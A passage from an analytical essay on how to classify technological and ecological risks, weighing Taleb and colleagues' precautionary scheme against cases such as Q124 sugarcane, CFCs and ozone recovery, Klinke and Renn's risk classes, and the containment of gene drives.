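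Selection also removes only the faults that people can see, and it can favour a fault that looks like a strength. Potatoes contain solanine, which poisons insects and fungi as well as people. A breeder who picks the plants that pests avoid may therefore pick the most poisonous ones. This kind of selection produced the Lenape potato, which went on sale before anyone found that it contained dangerous amounts of solanine. Breeders have made the same mistake with celery, and workers who picked and packed it sometimes developed severe skin reactions in sunlight.

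Taleb and colleagues accept that natural selection doesn't test whether food is safe for people. They rely on generations of farmers and cooks having tested it, which is reasonable for old varieties. But earlier generations never ate a variety that a breeder made last year. Charles made a similar point when he said that the fair comparison is with modern breeding programmes, not our ancestors' farms.

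Engineers also select plants. They discard those in which the new gene has landed in a bad place and evaluate the rest for several years. Researchers ran more than 10,000 field trials of engineered plants between 1986 and 1999. Engineers search more narrowly than ordinary breeders, who may start with 2,000 sister lines to get one variety. The teams that developed an engineered papaya and an engineered flax each began with about thirty. A smaller pool makes sense because engineers know from the start which gene they want, but it gives them fewer alternatives to compare.

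Taleb and colleagues have a good answer to the point about field trials: growing a crop for a few years on chosen plots is different from thousands of farmers slowly adopting it. American farmers took up herbicide-tolerant soybeans quickly, from about 17% of the soybean area in 1997 to 68% in 2001. But farmers can adopt conventional crops just as fast. In Iowa, hybrid maize went from less than a tenth of the maize area in 1935 to about nine-tenths in 1940. In both cases farmers could buy the seed from companies and expected it to be profitable, which has little to do with whether anyone engineered its genes.

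### A conventional variety on nearly every farm

Sugarcane growers plant cuttings, so all plants of a variety are genetic copies of one another. By 2000, the conventionally bred variety Q124 covered about 45% of Australia's cane land and made up close to 90% of the crop in central Queensland, according to *Sugarcane Orange Rust* (Rott, Sood and colleagues). It yielded well and resisted orange rust, a fungal disease that the industry thought minor. Then a new race of the fungus appeared that could infect Q124. Yields fell by as much as half, and the industry lost 150 to 210 million Australian dollars, according to *Phylogenetic placement of the sugarcane orange rust pathogen Puccinia kuehnii* (Braithwaite, Croft and colleagues, 2009).

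Small plantings could not have given a full warning of this, because some of the danger came from the size of the planting. A mutant fungus that can infect a rare variety soon runs out of plants, but one that can infect Q124 could move from farm to farm across a whole district. Rott and colleagues write that in Florida, too, new races of rust seem to arise as growers expand a variety over large areas. This is a problem for the bottom-up argument, because growers who copy whatever does best locally can end up planting the same variety everywhere without anyone planning it.

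Rott and colleagues suggest planting no variety on more than 20–25% of the land to prevent such losses. If a variety on 90% of the land loses half its yield, the region loses 45% of its crop. With a limit of 25%, the region would lose 12.5% to the same disease. The drawback is that, even in ordinary years, growers must plant the rest of their land with varieties they may like less.

The corn blight that struck the United States in 1970 had a similar but less obvious cause. Seed companies sold many different hybrids, but about 85% of the country's corn shared a trait known as Texas cytoplasm, which stops a plant from making pollen. Breeders had found the trait, not engineered it, and used it because it saved them from removing tassels by hand. A new strain of leaf blight was especially damaging to plants with this trait, and the country lost about 15% of its crop.

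An official could have seen from planting figures that Queensland depended on Q124, but the same official might have thought American corn was diverse because the hybrids had different names. Engineered crops pose the same problem, since seed companies often cross one inserted gene into many local varieties. It is more useful to ask what the plants have in common than to count the varieties.

Growers recovered from both outbreaks, so neither counts as ruin for the purposes of a near-ban. Sugar Research Australia's *Do you know your rusts* (2024) says growers used fungicide as a stopgap while they replaced Q124 with resistant varieties. American seed companies went back to corn without the Texas trait within a few years. Both recoveries were possible because breeders had kept alternatives. Supplies can still run short, as they did in Florida, where growers didn't have enough resistant cane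 for all their new plantings. *Orange Rust of Sugarcane* (Raid, 2010) records a similar disaster that began in 1978, when a different rust reached the Caribbean while one susceptible variety dominated the region. Losses reached 33% in the Dominican Republic and 50% in Mexico.

Taleb and colleagues can accept all this, since they name monoculture as a separate cause of systemic risk and want farmers to grow a wider range of crops. They also say that engineering promotes monoculture and makes it more dangerous, because the uniform crop then carries a change without a long history. Q124 doesn't refute that view, but it shows that conventional breeding doesn't prevent widespread failure. A regulator who exempted crops that breeders had developed step by step would have exempted both Q124 and the Texas corn.

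### Potatoes, toads and new surroundings

Defenders of engineered crops sometimes point out that potatoes and tomatoes arrived abruptly in Europe from the sixteenth century onwards and caused no environmental disaster. Taleb and colleagues call this "the potato fallacy". They reply that farmers in the Americas had already developed these plants by gradual tinkering in their own surroundings, and that a harmful plant would not have kept spreading. They also argue that a few harmless introductions don't prove that the next one will be harmless.

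The reply about evidence is correct, but it is an equally good objection to trusting a new bottom-up product because earlier ones did no harm. The reply about tinkering is weaker, because Andean farmers had tested potatoes against local pests and weather, and those tests couldn't show how the plants would behave in Ireland. Europe's real protection was that the potato took roughly two centuries to become a staple there.

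The potato had passed every local test for some 250 years when a new crop disease from the Americas reached Ireland in 1845. Millions of poor people there lived mainly on potatoes, and many grew a single variety, the Lumper. About a million people died in the famine that followed. British policy and Irish poverty made the famine far worse, so the plant was only part of the cause. But it is hard to argue that a harmful crop would have stopped spreading by itself.

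Species that people move to new places pose a more general problem for the argument. Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that damaged sugarcane. The toads had little effect on the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. Brown tree snakes, which probably reached Guam in military cargo after the Second World War, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. Nobody designed either animal, or the Old World diseases that had evolved alongside people there and then killed a large share of the population of the Americas. Taleb and colleagues mention the diseases as an exception, but only in brackets.

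Charles raised this objection, and Taleb and colleagues replied that invasive species are dangerous because people move them out of the environments where they evolved. They argue that every place is foreign to an engineered organism, since it didn't evolve anywhere. The first part of the reply is right, and it narrows what counts as "testing", because a history of selection is evidence of safety only in conditions like those in which the selection took place.

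The second part goes too far. An engineered maize plant has one or a few new genes among tens of thousands that farmers and breeders have selected for millennia, and it still needs people to sow it. The new gene might cause trouble, and regulators should ask what it does, but it doesn't make the whole plant foreign to the cornfield. Cane toads in Queensland had only evolved genes, yet they were much more foreign to the animals around them.

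### Where the European Union now draws the line

European legislators recently decided which new plants need the strict rules for genetically modified organisms. Their Regulation 2026/1388 covers plants made by editing the plant's own genes at a chosen place, or by adding a gene from a species with which the plant could breed. It divides them into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could occur naturally or that conventional breeders could have produced, according to a memorandum from the UK's environment department (Defra, 2026). Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, developers can market it much like a conventional one. Plants with more extensive or complex changes fall into category 2, where developers still need a risk assessment and an authorisation.

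In *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the European Parliament describes this as a move towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up, "not how they were made". The 2004 American committee had asked for something similar and had criticised the European practice of evaluating only engineered foods before sale.

Taleb and colleagues' definition would put every edited plant on the top-down side, because someone targeted a gene to get an effect. The European rules may treat the same plant as equivalent to a conventional one. The European approach makes more sense if the concern is what the plant will do, since identical plants will behave identically in the same field. If the concern is the lack of slow, local testing, it matters how fast and how widely farmers adopt the plant. The European categories don't depend on adoption, so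 a category 1 sugarcane could cover 90% of a district, as Q124 did.

The method still matters in some cases. At Parliament's request, developers can't place a plant in category 1 if they engineered it to tolerate herbicides or to produce insecticide. European law has long exempted older forms of mutation breeding from these rules, so a herbicide-tolerant plant that came from random mutation can escape requirements that apply to an edited plant with the same mutation. Farmers spray tolerant crops directly, and weeds evolve resistance when many farmers use the same herbicide. These are reasons to pay attention to the trait, and they apply to both plants. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, also point out that the reform offers no similar route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

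Little has changed for farmers so far. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, edited plants remain under the existing rules for genetically modified organisms.

### Five features in one label

"Top-down" combines the size of a change, the amount of testing before release, the speed of adoption, the uniformity of use and the difficulty of correcting errors. These often go together, as they would if a company sold an untested new organism to the whole world in a year. But each can occur without design, and each can be missing from a designed product:

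| Feature | Present without top-down design | Missing from a designed product |
|---|---|---|
| Large change | A mutant plant with hundreds of random mutations | A plant with one edited DNA letter |
| Little testing in the conditions of use | Cane toads in Queensland | Engineered papaya, after years of evaluation |
| Rapid adoption | Hybrid maize in Iowa | Golden rice, which few farmers grew two decades after its invention |
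| Uniform use | Q124 | A bridge that engineers designed for one river |
| Errors that are hard to correct | Brown tree snakes on Guam | Vioxx, which its maker could withdraw |

Size and testing mainly affect the chance that a serious fault gets through. Adoption and uniformity affect how many people it reaches, and the ability to correct errors affects how long it lasts. For ordinary losses, an analyst can multiply chance, reach and duration to get the expected loss. Suppose a conventional crop variety has a 1% chance of a hidden fault, covers 90% of a region and would take three seasons to replace. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.9 × 3, or 2.7% of one season's crop. An engineered variety with three times the chance of a fault (3%), but planted on a tenth of the land and replaceable in two seasons, has an expected loss of 0.6%, less than a quarter as much.

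Even a small change can therefore be risky if everyone receives it at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty routine update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Sending it first to one customer in a hundred would have exposed the fault while crashing only a small fraction of those computers.

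Taleb and colleagues' best insight concerns this kind of gradual exposure, which regulators can also require of designed products. They could limit a new crop to 1% of a region's land at first and let its share double every two years if nothing goes wrong, reaching 32% after ten years. Most farmers would have to wait for a better crop, which would hurt them if the old one is failing. The method also works only for things that stay where people put them, which rules out some organisms.

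## What happens when the three distinctions disagree?

Three yes-or-no distinctions allow eight combinations. The two-column table has room for only two of them: local, recoverable and bottom-up in one column, and systemic, irreversible and top-down in the other. The other six have real examples too:

| Reach | Recovery | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Reversible | Bottom-up | Orange rust in Queensland's Q124 sugarcane |
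| Local | Reversible | Top-down | The chemical spill into the Rhine in 1986 |
| Local | Irreversible | Bottom-up | The loss of Easter Island's palms |
| Local | Irreversible | Top-down | Dams on Alabama's Coosa River, which wiped out some thirty species of snail |
| Global | Reversible, slowly | Bottom-up | Nitrous oxide from manure |
| Global | Reversible, slowly | Top-down | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
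| Global | Irreversible | Bottom-up | Stone Age hunting, which helped to kill off mammoths and other large animals on several continents |
| Global | Irreversible | Top-down | Plutonium that nuclear weapons tests left in soils worldwide |

The 1986 Rhine spill began with a fire at a chemical warehouse in Basel. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) lists it with Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as one of three disasters that year that turned the public against large technologies. It also reports that the spill had hardly any major long-term effect on the river's ecosystem. A less clear case is Easter Island, which Avin and colleagues cite as a society that cut down too many palms and then ran short of food. The palm is extinct, but archaeologists dispute how far the human population fell, and rats also contributed to the loss of the palms by eating their seeds.

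None of the three distinctions measures how bad a harm is, so a harm can be global, permanent and engineered and still be minor. The plutonium in the last row has a half-life of about 24,000 years and nobody can collect it, but it adds very little to the radiation people receive from nature. Taleb and colleagues wrote their strict rule for cases of this kind, although the plutonium falls far short of ruin.

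Finding one example of each combination shows that all eight are possible, but not how common each one is. To find out whether design is a useful warning sign, a researcher would need a random sample of technologies, including the many that have done little harm, such as the zip fastener.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In the 1920s, household refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which sometimes leaked and poisoned people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, looked for a gas that was neither poisonous nor flammable, and he and his colleagues settled on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers later put them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam. As intended, CFCs were safe in a kitchen, because they hardly react with anything.

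The same stability lets them last until air currents carry them to the stratosphere, where ozone shields life from harmful ultraviolet radiation. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains that ultraviolet radiation there breaks the gases apart and frees their chlorine, along with bromine from related chemicals. Over Antarctica, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form, and reactions involving the cloud particles let the chlorine and bromine destroy ozone. A chlorine atom survives the process, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

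The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. The damage had begun much earlier, when nobody had the instruments to see it. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* reports simulations in which ozone in the upper stratosphere was already declining between 1950 and 1964, and the decline was about eleven times as large as the model's natural variation.

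CFCs count against the view that gradual, local testing catches dangerous products. They came from a laboratory, but their use grew over decades, and local experience with them was good throughout. A town could have tried them for twenty years and found nothing wrong, because the CFCs it leaked mixed into the whole atmosphere and their share of the damage was far too small to measure.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts these chemicals, in September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. American government economists had already judged that the benefits of cutting CFCs, chiefly fewer skin cancers, far outweighed the costs, so governments didn't need a special rule about ruin to justify the treaty. NASA scientists later simulated a world without the treaty, in which about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

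Recovery only requires people to stop releasing the gases, not to remove them, but the gases leave the air slowly. CFC-12, one of the most common, lasts about a century on average. If all emissions stopped today, about 61% of the CFC-12 now in the air would still be there in fifty years.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, co-sponsors an assessment of the ozone layer every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the dates from the 2022 assessment for a return to the ozone levels of 1980, provided that current policies continue:

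| Region | Expected return to 1980 levels |
|---|---|
| Most of the world | Around 2040 |
| Arctic | Around 2045 |
| Antarctic | Around 2066 |

The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Someone who was twenty when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 will be about ninety-nine when the Antarctic ozone recovers. The loss is therefore reversible for humanity, but most people who were adults in 1987 will not live to see it reversed. The recovery also won't bring back anyone who died of skin cancer caused by the thinning.

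The size of the ozone hole in any single year is poor evidence of progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and its peak ozone loss was over a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and it would have been roughly a tenth to a fifth larger with ozone-depleting chemicals at their 2000 levels. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex and still expects recovery later this century.

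The condition about current policies matters because people are still releasing ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty exempts feedstocks, the chemicals that factories turn into other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 3.6% typically escapes, and the total used is growing. Without new controls, it estimates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to eleven.

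*Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* calculates that 2,040 launches a year would reduce ozone across most of the world by 0.29% in 2030, about a seventh of the 2% still missing since CFCs began damaging the ozone layer.

Farming now damages the ozone layer too. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* calls nitrous oxide the most important ozone-depleting substance today and attributes 54–69% of human emissions of it to food systems, mainly through fertiliser and manure. Farmers have spread manure for thousands of years, while chemists developed synthetic fertiliser in the early twentieth century. Both release the same gas, with the same effect on ozone, so a regulator would have no good reason to treat them differently because of their origin.

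### Eight criteria and six classes

In the two-column table, CFCs belong on the right for reach and origin and on the left for recovery, so it gives no clear advice about them. Klinke and Renn worked out a scheme that can take such cases. They developed it for the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a body of scientists that advises the German government and of which Renn was a member. It uses eight criteria:

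- the extent of the damage;
- its probability;
- incertitude, meaning the uncertainty that remains after anyone has estimated the probability;
- ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads;
- persistency, or how long it lasts;
- reversibility, or whether people can restore the earlier state, for example by replanting a forest;
- the delay between the cause and the damage;
- the potential for mobilisation, meaning how strongly the risk offends people's interests and values and leads them to protest.

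Nothing on the list concerns how people developed the technology. A new design may rate high for incertitude, but so may a new natural disease.

Even two ratings per criterion would give 256 combinations. Klinke and Renn reduce these to six classes by grouping risks that reach an extreme on one or more criteria. The class names come from Greek myth. Damocles sat at a banquet under a sword that hung by a thread, the Cyclops had one eye and saw only one side of things, and the oracle Pythia gave ambiguous warnings. Pandora's box released evils that nobody could put back. Cassandra's prophecies were true, but nobody believed them, and the sight of Medusa turned people to stone.

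| Class | Typical features | Examples | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very large damage, low probability | Nuclear power, dams, meteorite impacts | Science-based |
| Cyclops | Large damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes, AIDS, nuclear early-warning systems | Science-based |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Sudden climate change, some genetic engineering, mad cow disease (BSE) | Precautionary |
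| Pandora's box | Both uncertain, but the effects are widespread and persistent | Long-lived organic pollutants, chemicals that disrupt hormones | Precautionary |
| Cassandra | Both high, with a long delay | Gradual climate change, loss of biodiversity | Discursive |
| Medusa | Both low in experts' view, but strong public fear | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

Under a science-based strategy, engineers reduce the damage that an accident could do and add backup systems, and researchers try to estimate any unknown probabilities. Under a precautionary strategy, officials restrict the use of the technology to certain places or periods and fund research into substitutes. Discursive strategies use discussion to get governments and companies to accept responsibility for distant harm from a Cassandra risk. For a Medusa risk, they use it to build trust, for instance by giving people who live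 near a transmitter a part in licensing it. Officials can combine the strategies, but each class of risk has one main strategy.

Klinke and Renn expect risks to move between classes. Their example is an imaginary chemical that is persistent, used worldwide and suspected of irreversible effects, which puts it in the Pandora's box class. If research confirms the suspicion, governments should ban or replace it. If users can keep it from spreading everywhere, it moves to the Pythia class, and then to Cyclops once the damage is better understood. The aim is to bring every risk into a "normal area", where officials can compare costs and benefits in the usual way.

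CFCs fit this pattern quite well. After the 1974 warning, they would have belonged in Pandora's box because they were persistent, present everywhere and suspected of causing harm. Once scientists had established the damage, the long delay made them more like a Cassandra risk. The phase-out is now slowly moving them towards the normal area. The two-column table can't show this movement, although what officials could reasonably conclude about CFCs changed a great deal between 1974 and 1987.

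However, the scheme does little to separate global risks from local ones. It uses ubiquity, persistency and irreversibility to define only one class, Pandora's box. The Damocles class includes both dams and meteorites, though a burst dam can flood a valley and a large enough meteorite could end civilisation. An official who knows only that a risk is in the Damocles class can't tell whether anyone would survive to recover from it.

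Klinke and Renn disagree with Taleb and colleagues about risks that are well understood but could end in total loss. Suppose scientists agreed that a technology had a one in a million chance of ending human life. Klinke and Renn would class it as Damocles, because the damage is huge and the probability is low and well known, and the main response would be to make it safer. Taleb and colleagues would forbid it. Klinke and Renn allow society to reject a technology if nobody can reduce the potential disaster, but they let its benefits count in that decision. They use precaution mainly where knowledge is poor, whereas Taleb and colleagues use it where the loss would be total. A regulator has reason to care about both poor knowledge and total loss, but neither scheme is designed to cover both.

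The Medusa class also depends on the experts being right. In 1990 British officials assured a worried public that beef was safe despite BSE, but in 1996 the government announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal brain disease in people. An official using this scheme in 1990 could have classed BSE as a Medusa risk and tried to calm the public. By 1999 Klinke and Renn had put BSE in the Pythia class, as a danger that scientists could not yet measure.

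The classes depend on the type of harm as well as its cause. Greenhouse gases appear under Cassandra because of gradual warming and under Pythia because of possible sudden changes, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. This seems right, because the same emissions may do both kinds of harm and a government can prepare for each differently.

### How bad, how widespread and how long

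In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). He gave the thinning of the ozone layer as an example of a global but endurable risk. In a 2008 book with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, he used a larger grid, with four levels of scope (personal, local, global and transgenerational) and three of intensity (imperceptible, endurable and terminal). An existential risk, such as human extinction, is both transgenerational and terminal. The grid gives severity its own axis, which the plutonium example showed was missing.

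Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objects that the scope axis mixes space with time. The categories personal, local and global describe how far a harm reaches at one moment, while transgenerational describes a harm that affects everyone now alive and all later generations. The axis therefore has no category for a harm that is narrow but lasting. Torres's example is a survivable mutation in a person's eggs or sperm, which can pass down one family indefinitely. The loss of the Coosa River snails is also hard to place, because it is local and permanent.

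Bostrom and Ćirković include permanence in their definitions of both scope and intensity. They count a harm as terminal if it kills people or "permanently and drastically" lowers their quality of life, so people can survive some terminal harms. Torres also points out that "imperceptible" isn't an alternative to "endurable", because people can endure a harm that nobody notices.

Torres replaces the grid with three separate measures: how far a harm reaches, whether it lasts for a few generations or permanently, and whether people survive it. If rising seas covered the Maldives, the loss would be permanent but not global. The volcanic winter after the Toba eruption, which lasted six to ten years, was global but temporary. People could survive a permanent worldwide tyranny, but Torres argues that it might destroy the value of the future as completely as extinction would.

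The objection is sound, and it supports keeping reach and recovery separate. It barely affects Bostrom's purpose of picking out existential risks, because they are global and permanent on either version. But Torres's measure of time has only two values, so ozone depletion, which lasts a few generations, shares a category with a volcanic winter that was over within ten years. A regulator deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know how many years the harm would last.

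### The system, the route and the failure to prevent it

Avin and colleagues turn their three conditions for a global catastrophe into a classification, which describes each scenario by the system damaged, the route of spread and the failure of prevention. They arrange the systems in levels, from physical processes, cells and organs up to ecosystems, food supply and health care. They then place eight scenarios in a table of systems and routes:

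- asteroid impact
- volcanic super-eruption
- natural pandemic
- ecosystem collapse
- nuclear war
- an engineered pathogen
- weaponised artificial intelligence
- the sudden end of a project to cool the planet

Ozone depletion isn't among the eight, but it fits the method. The system at risk is the ozone layer, which protects living cells from ultraviolet radiation, and the route is the air. As for prevention, chemical makers tested whether CFCs were flammable or toxic, but no institution was responsible for asking what they would do in the stratosphere.

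An official can do more with such a description than with the label "global", because each part suggests a different remedy. Natural and engineered pathogens, for instance, can spread by the same routes, so limiting contact between people helps against both. Avin and colleagues also suggest using the table's empty boxes to look for unstudied dangers, and the systems and routes to decide which specialists to consult.

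Origin matters again in the third part of the method. A pandemic that began because a government neglected its veterinary services calls for different prevention from one that escaped from a laboratory, even if the diseases are equally bad. Avin and colleagues explain that they left failures of prevention out of their table because including them would split each scenario into many finer ones. A laboratory accident alone could result from a careless worker, too few staff or weak enforcement.

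The method also doesn't show whether a harm is permanent, because a scenario's place in the table doesn't record how long the damage would last or whether the survivors could repair it. An official would need to know both to tell a catastrophe from ruin.

### All, any or a score

Once there are several criteria, someone has to decide how to combine them. A strict rule could apply only if all the criteria hold, if any of them holds, or if a weighted score passes some level. With the three original distinctions, the number of combinations that call for the strict rule varies widely:

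| Rule | Combinations covered, out of eight | Does it cover CFCs? |
|---|---|---|
| All three must hold | 1 | Depends on the time horizon |
| At least two must hold | 4 | Yes |
| Any one suffices | 7 | Yes |

If the strict rule applies only to risks that are irreversible, global and engineered, then CFCs plainly meet the last two conditions, and whether the rule covers them depends on whether the ozone loss is reversible. Antarctic ozone should recover about 79 years after the treaty. Even if two governments agreed on all the science, one with a fifty-year horizon would call the loss irreversible and apply the strict rule, while one with a hundred-year horizon would call it reversible and weigh costs and benefits.

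If meeting any one criterion is enough, CFCs qualify by their global reach, whatever time horizon is used to judge reversibility. But because design is one of the three criteria, the strict rule would also cover every engineered product, including the zip fastener, and a near-ban on all of them would be absurd.

A score avoids both problems but creates another. Suppose officials rate CFCs and the Coosa dams from 1 to 10 for reach, permanence and design. They might give these ratings, where the last two columns show the average with equal weights and with weights of 30%, 60% and 10%:

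| | Reach | Permanence | Design | Equal weights | 30/60/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 10 | 4 | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Coosa dams | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

CFCs rank as more serious than the dams with equal weights, and as less serious with the other weights. No measurement can settle which weights are right, because they reflect how much people care about permanence compared with reach. A company that makes CFCs would obviously have an interest in which weights are used.

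Adding the ratings also lets a high rating make up for a low one. The dams score 7 or more even though they could never affect anyone outside the region. Multiplying reach by permanence gives 40 for CFCs and 10 for the dams, which seems closer to the truth, since a lasting loss does more harm when it affects more people and places. But a permanence rating of 10 doesn't mean the effect lasts two and a half times as long as one rated 4, so multiplying real figures, such as years and numbers of people, would be better where they are available.

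Klinke and Renn use an "any" rule to select risks for special treatment, so an extreme rating on one criterion is enough to put a risk in a class. This is much less drastic than it would be for Taleb and colleagues, because most of the classes lead to something milder than a ban. Klinke and Renn give no formula for trading one criterion against another. They regard those trade-offs, the choice of criteria and the choice of how to cope with remaining uncertainty as value judgements, and they want the public to take part in all three.

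A graded scheme has clear advantages for mixed cases. Regulators can match the response to the reason for concern, for example by seeking substitutes for a persistent chemical and improving emergency planning for a power station. A small change in the evidence also usually leads to a small change in policy, whereas under a yes-or-no rule a recovery time of 101 years instead of 99 could mean a ban instead of a licence.

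The main drawback is complexity. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, ask whether agencies with limited time can handle eight criteria, some with several parts. They keep all eight and propose adding a "traffic light" that sorts risks into normal, intermediate and intolerable. This makes the result easier to act on, but someone still has to rate each risk on every criterion. The list of criteria also tends to grow. The 2006 article adds a separate criterion for unfairness between those who benefit and those who bear the risk. Yet the classes leave out small accidents that add up to many deaths, such as car crashes.

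More ratings also mean more chances of a mistake. If each rating independently has a 90% chance of being right, all three simple labels will be right 73% of the time, but all eight criteria only 43%. An error in one of the eight may leave the class unchanged, while an error in one of the three labels can reverse the decision. But with eight criteria, officials will find it harder to tell which error produced a bad result, and a company will find it harder to predict how officials will treat its product.

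Under yes-or-no schemes, people still disagree about values when they choose definitions, as the two governments with different horizons do, but the disagreement may go unnoticed. Weights make it visible, although lobbyists can then argue over the numbers.

A reasonable compromise is to use different rules for different decisions. Any one warning sign, such as worldwide spread or a very long life in the air, could be enough to require research and monitoring, because a false alarm would then do little harm. Banning every use should require much more, including evidence that the harm would be severe. American regulators did something like this in 1978, when they banned CFCs from most spray cans because cheap substitutes were available, but still allowed them in refrigerators, which had no cheap alternative.

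## Can a released organism be contained or recalled?

An organism that breeds in the wild can keep increasing after people stop releasing it, whereas the amount of CFCs in the air can only fall once emissions stop. Recovery therefore depends on whether anything removes the organism. Genetically modified crops are fairly easy to contain, since farmers sow them in fields and remove them at harvest. Frieß, von Gleich and Giese (2019), in *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases*, note that regulators assume this kind of release, limited to a certain number of organisms in a particular region for a set period. Gene drives can exceed all these limits, and some developers intend them to.

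A gene drive is a genetic element that a parent passes to more than the usual half of its offspring. Animals carry two copies of most genes and pass on one at random, so a new version that neither helps nor harms them stays about as common as it started. If a mosquito with one copy of a drive passes it to all its offspring, the drive's share of the copies of that gene almost doubles each generation at first. A drive that starts at one in a thousand copies reaches about 64% after ten generations and 98% after twelve. A strong drive can spread even if it weakens its carriers. Researchers could therefore use a drive to spread a gene that stops mosquitoes from transmitting malaria, or a gene that damages fertility and shrinks the population.

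### Three designs under one label

That calculation describes only one kind of gene drive. In *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, Naegeli, Bresson and colleagues (2020) explain that some designs could in theory spread through every interbreeding population and persist indefinitely, while others would stay in one area or fade away. An official who knows only that an insect carries a gene drive therefore can't tell how far the drive will spread or whether anyone can undo it.

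| Design | Expected reach | How long it lasts | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propagating | Potentially every connected population of the species | Indefinitely, unless resistance spreads | No proven method |
| Threshold-dependent | The release area, and its neighbours if enough migrants arrive | Indefinitely, while it stays above the threshold | Enough wild insects to push it below the threshold |
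| Self-exhausting | Mainly the release area | The drive fades, but the trait may remain | Ending releases, then natural selection |

A very small release can start a self-propagating gene drive, and a few migrants can start it again elsewhere. *Recent advances in threshold-dependent gene drives for mosquitoes* (Leftwich, Edgington and colleagues, 2018) states that such drives will inevitably cross political borders. A drive can spread only through mating, although Frieß and colleagues warn that one type might enter related species that sometimes interbreed with the first. Resistant mutations could stop the drive, but nobody can count on them to appear when needed. A drive that wipes out a population disappears with it, but this does not restore the population.

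A threshold-dependent drive spreads only if its carriers make up more than a certain share of the population. In the simplest version, matings between modified and wild insects leave no surviving young, so a larger share of the rarer type's matings fail. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a release brings the modified type to 60% of the insects in a valley. If they mate at random, 36% of matings are between two modified insects and 16% are between two wild ones. The modified type then makes up 36/52, or 69%, of the next generation, and 84%, 96% and nearly 100% of the three after that. If modified migrants make up 5% of the insects in the next valley, the modified type there falls to 0.3% in one generation and soon dies out.

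Fruit flies in cages have behaved much like this. Leftwich and colleagues describe an experiment by Buchman and colleagues in which the drive took over when modified flies made up 60, 70 or 80% of the starting population, and disappeared when they made up 20, 30 or 40%. A different design took over in cages after releases above 61%. In the Buchman experiment, the drive spread more slowly and died out faster than the model predicted, so the modification probably weakened the flies in some unmeasured way.

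The boundary is less reliable in open country, because migrants keep arriving. Leftwich and colleagues cite a model of a design in which the first generation of hybrids survives. If the modification reduced the insects' fitness by 5%, this drive could take over a neighbouring population once the two exchanged about 5% of their insects every generation. The modellers found no conditions in which the stricter design, where hybrids die, would spread next door. A one-time influx of 5% is harmless with either design. Oberhofer, Ivy and Hay (2021), in *Split versions of Cleave and Rescue selfish genetic elements*, add that migration and insect density near a border are often hard to measure. A drive might therefore spread beyond its target area, or incoming wild insects might eliminate it there.

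The threshold also offers a way to remove the drive, which is to release wild insects until the modified type falls below it. For a population of one million insects, and ignoring differences in health, the smallest releases that would work are roughly these:

| Threshold | Modified insects needed to start the drive | Wild insects needed to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 430,000 | 2.3 million |
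| 50% | 1 million | 1 million |
| 61% | 1.6 million | 640,000 |

A drive that is easy to start is therefore hard to remove. Leftwich and colleagues raise the practical objection that removing one would require a health ministry to release huge numbers of the mosquitoes that carry the disease it is fighting. With some designs the ministry could release only males, which don't bite, but removal would take longer.

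A self-exhausting drive has two genetic parts. One carries the desired trait, and the other helps that trait spread but gains no lasting advantage itself, so it becomes rarer and the drive runs down. Oberhofer and colleagues built such a drive in fruit flies. The trait spread to high frequency while the driving part declined, and when they later added wild flies, the trait spread no further. The drawback is that a self-exhausting drive may run down before the trait takes over. In their model, an older self-exhausting design released at 10–20% of the population spread the trait for a while and then stalled, whereas a self-sustaining drive took over from every release size they modelled.

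The trait can long outlast the drive. Once the drive has run down, natural selection removes the trait only if it reduces reproduction in the insects that carry it. If each copy reduces reproduction by 5%, the trait takes about 86 generations to fall from 90% of gene copies to 10%. With a 1% reduction it takes about 440 generations, and with no reduction the trait may never disappear. Oberhofer and colleagues suggest that designers could speed up the loss by building in a reproductive disadvantage. The usual name for these drives, "self-limiting", refers to how far the trait will spread, so a regulator should ask separately how long it will stay.

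### The drive that people have already released

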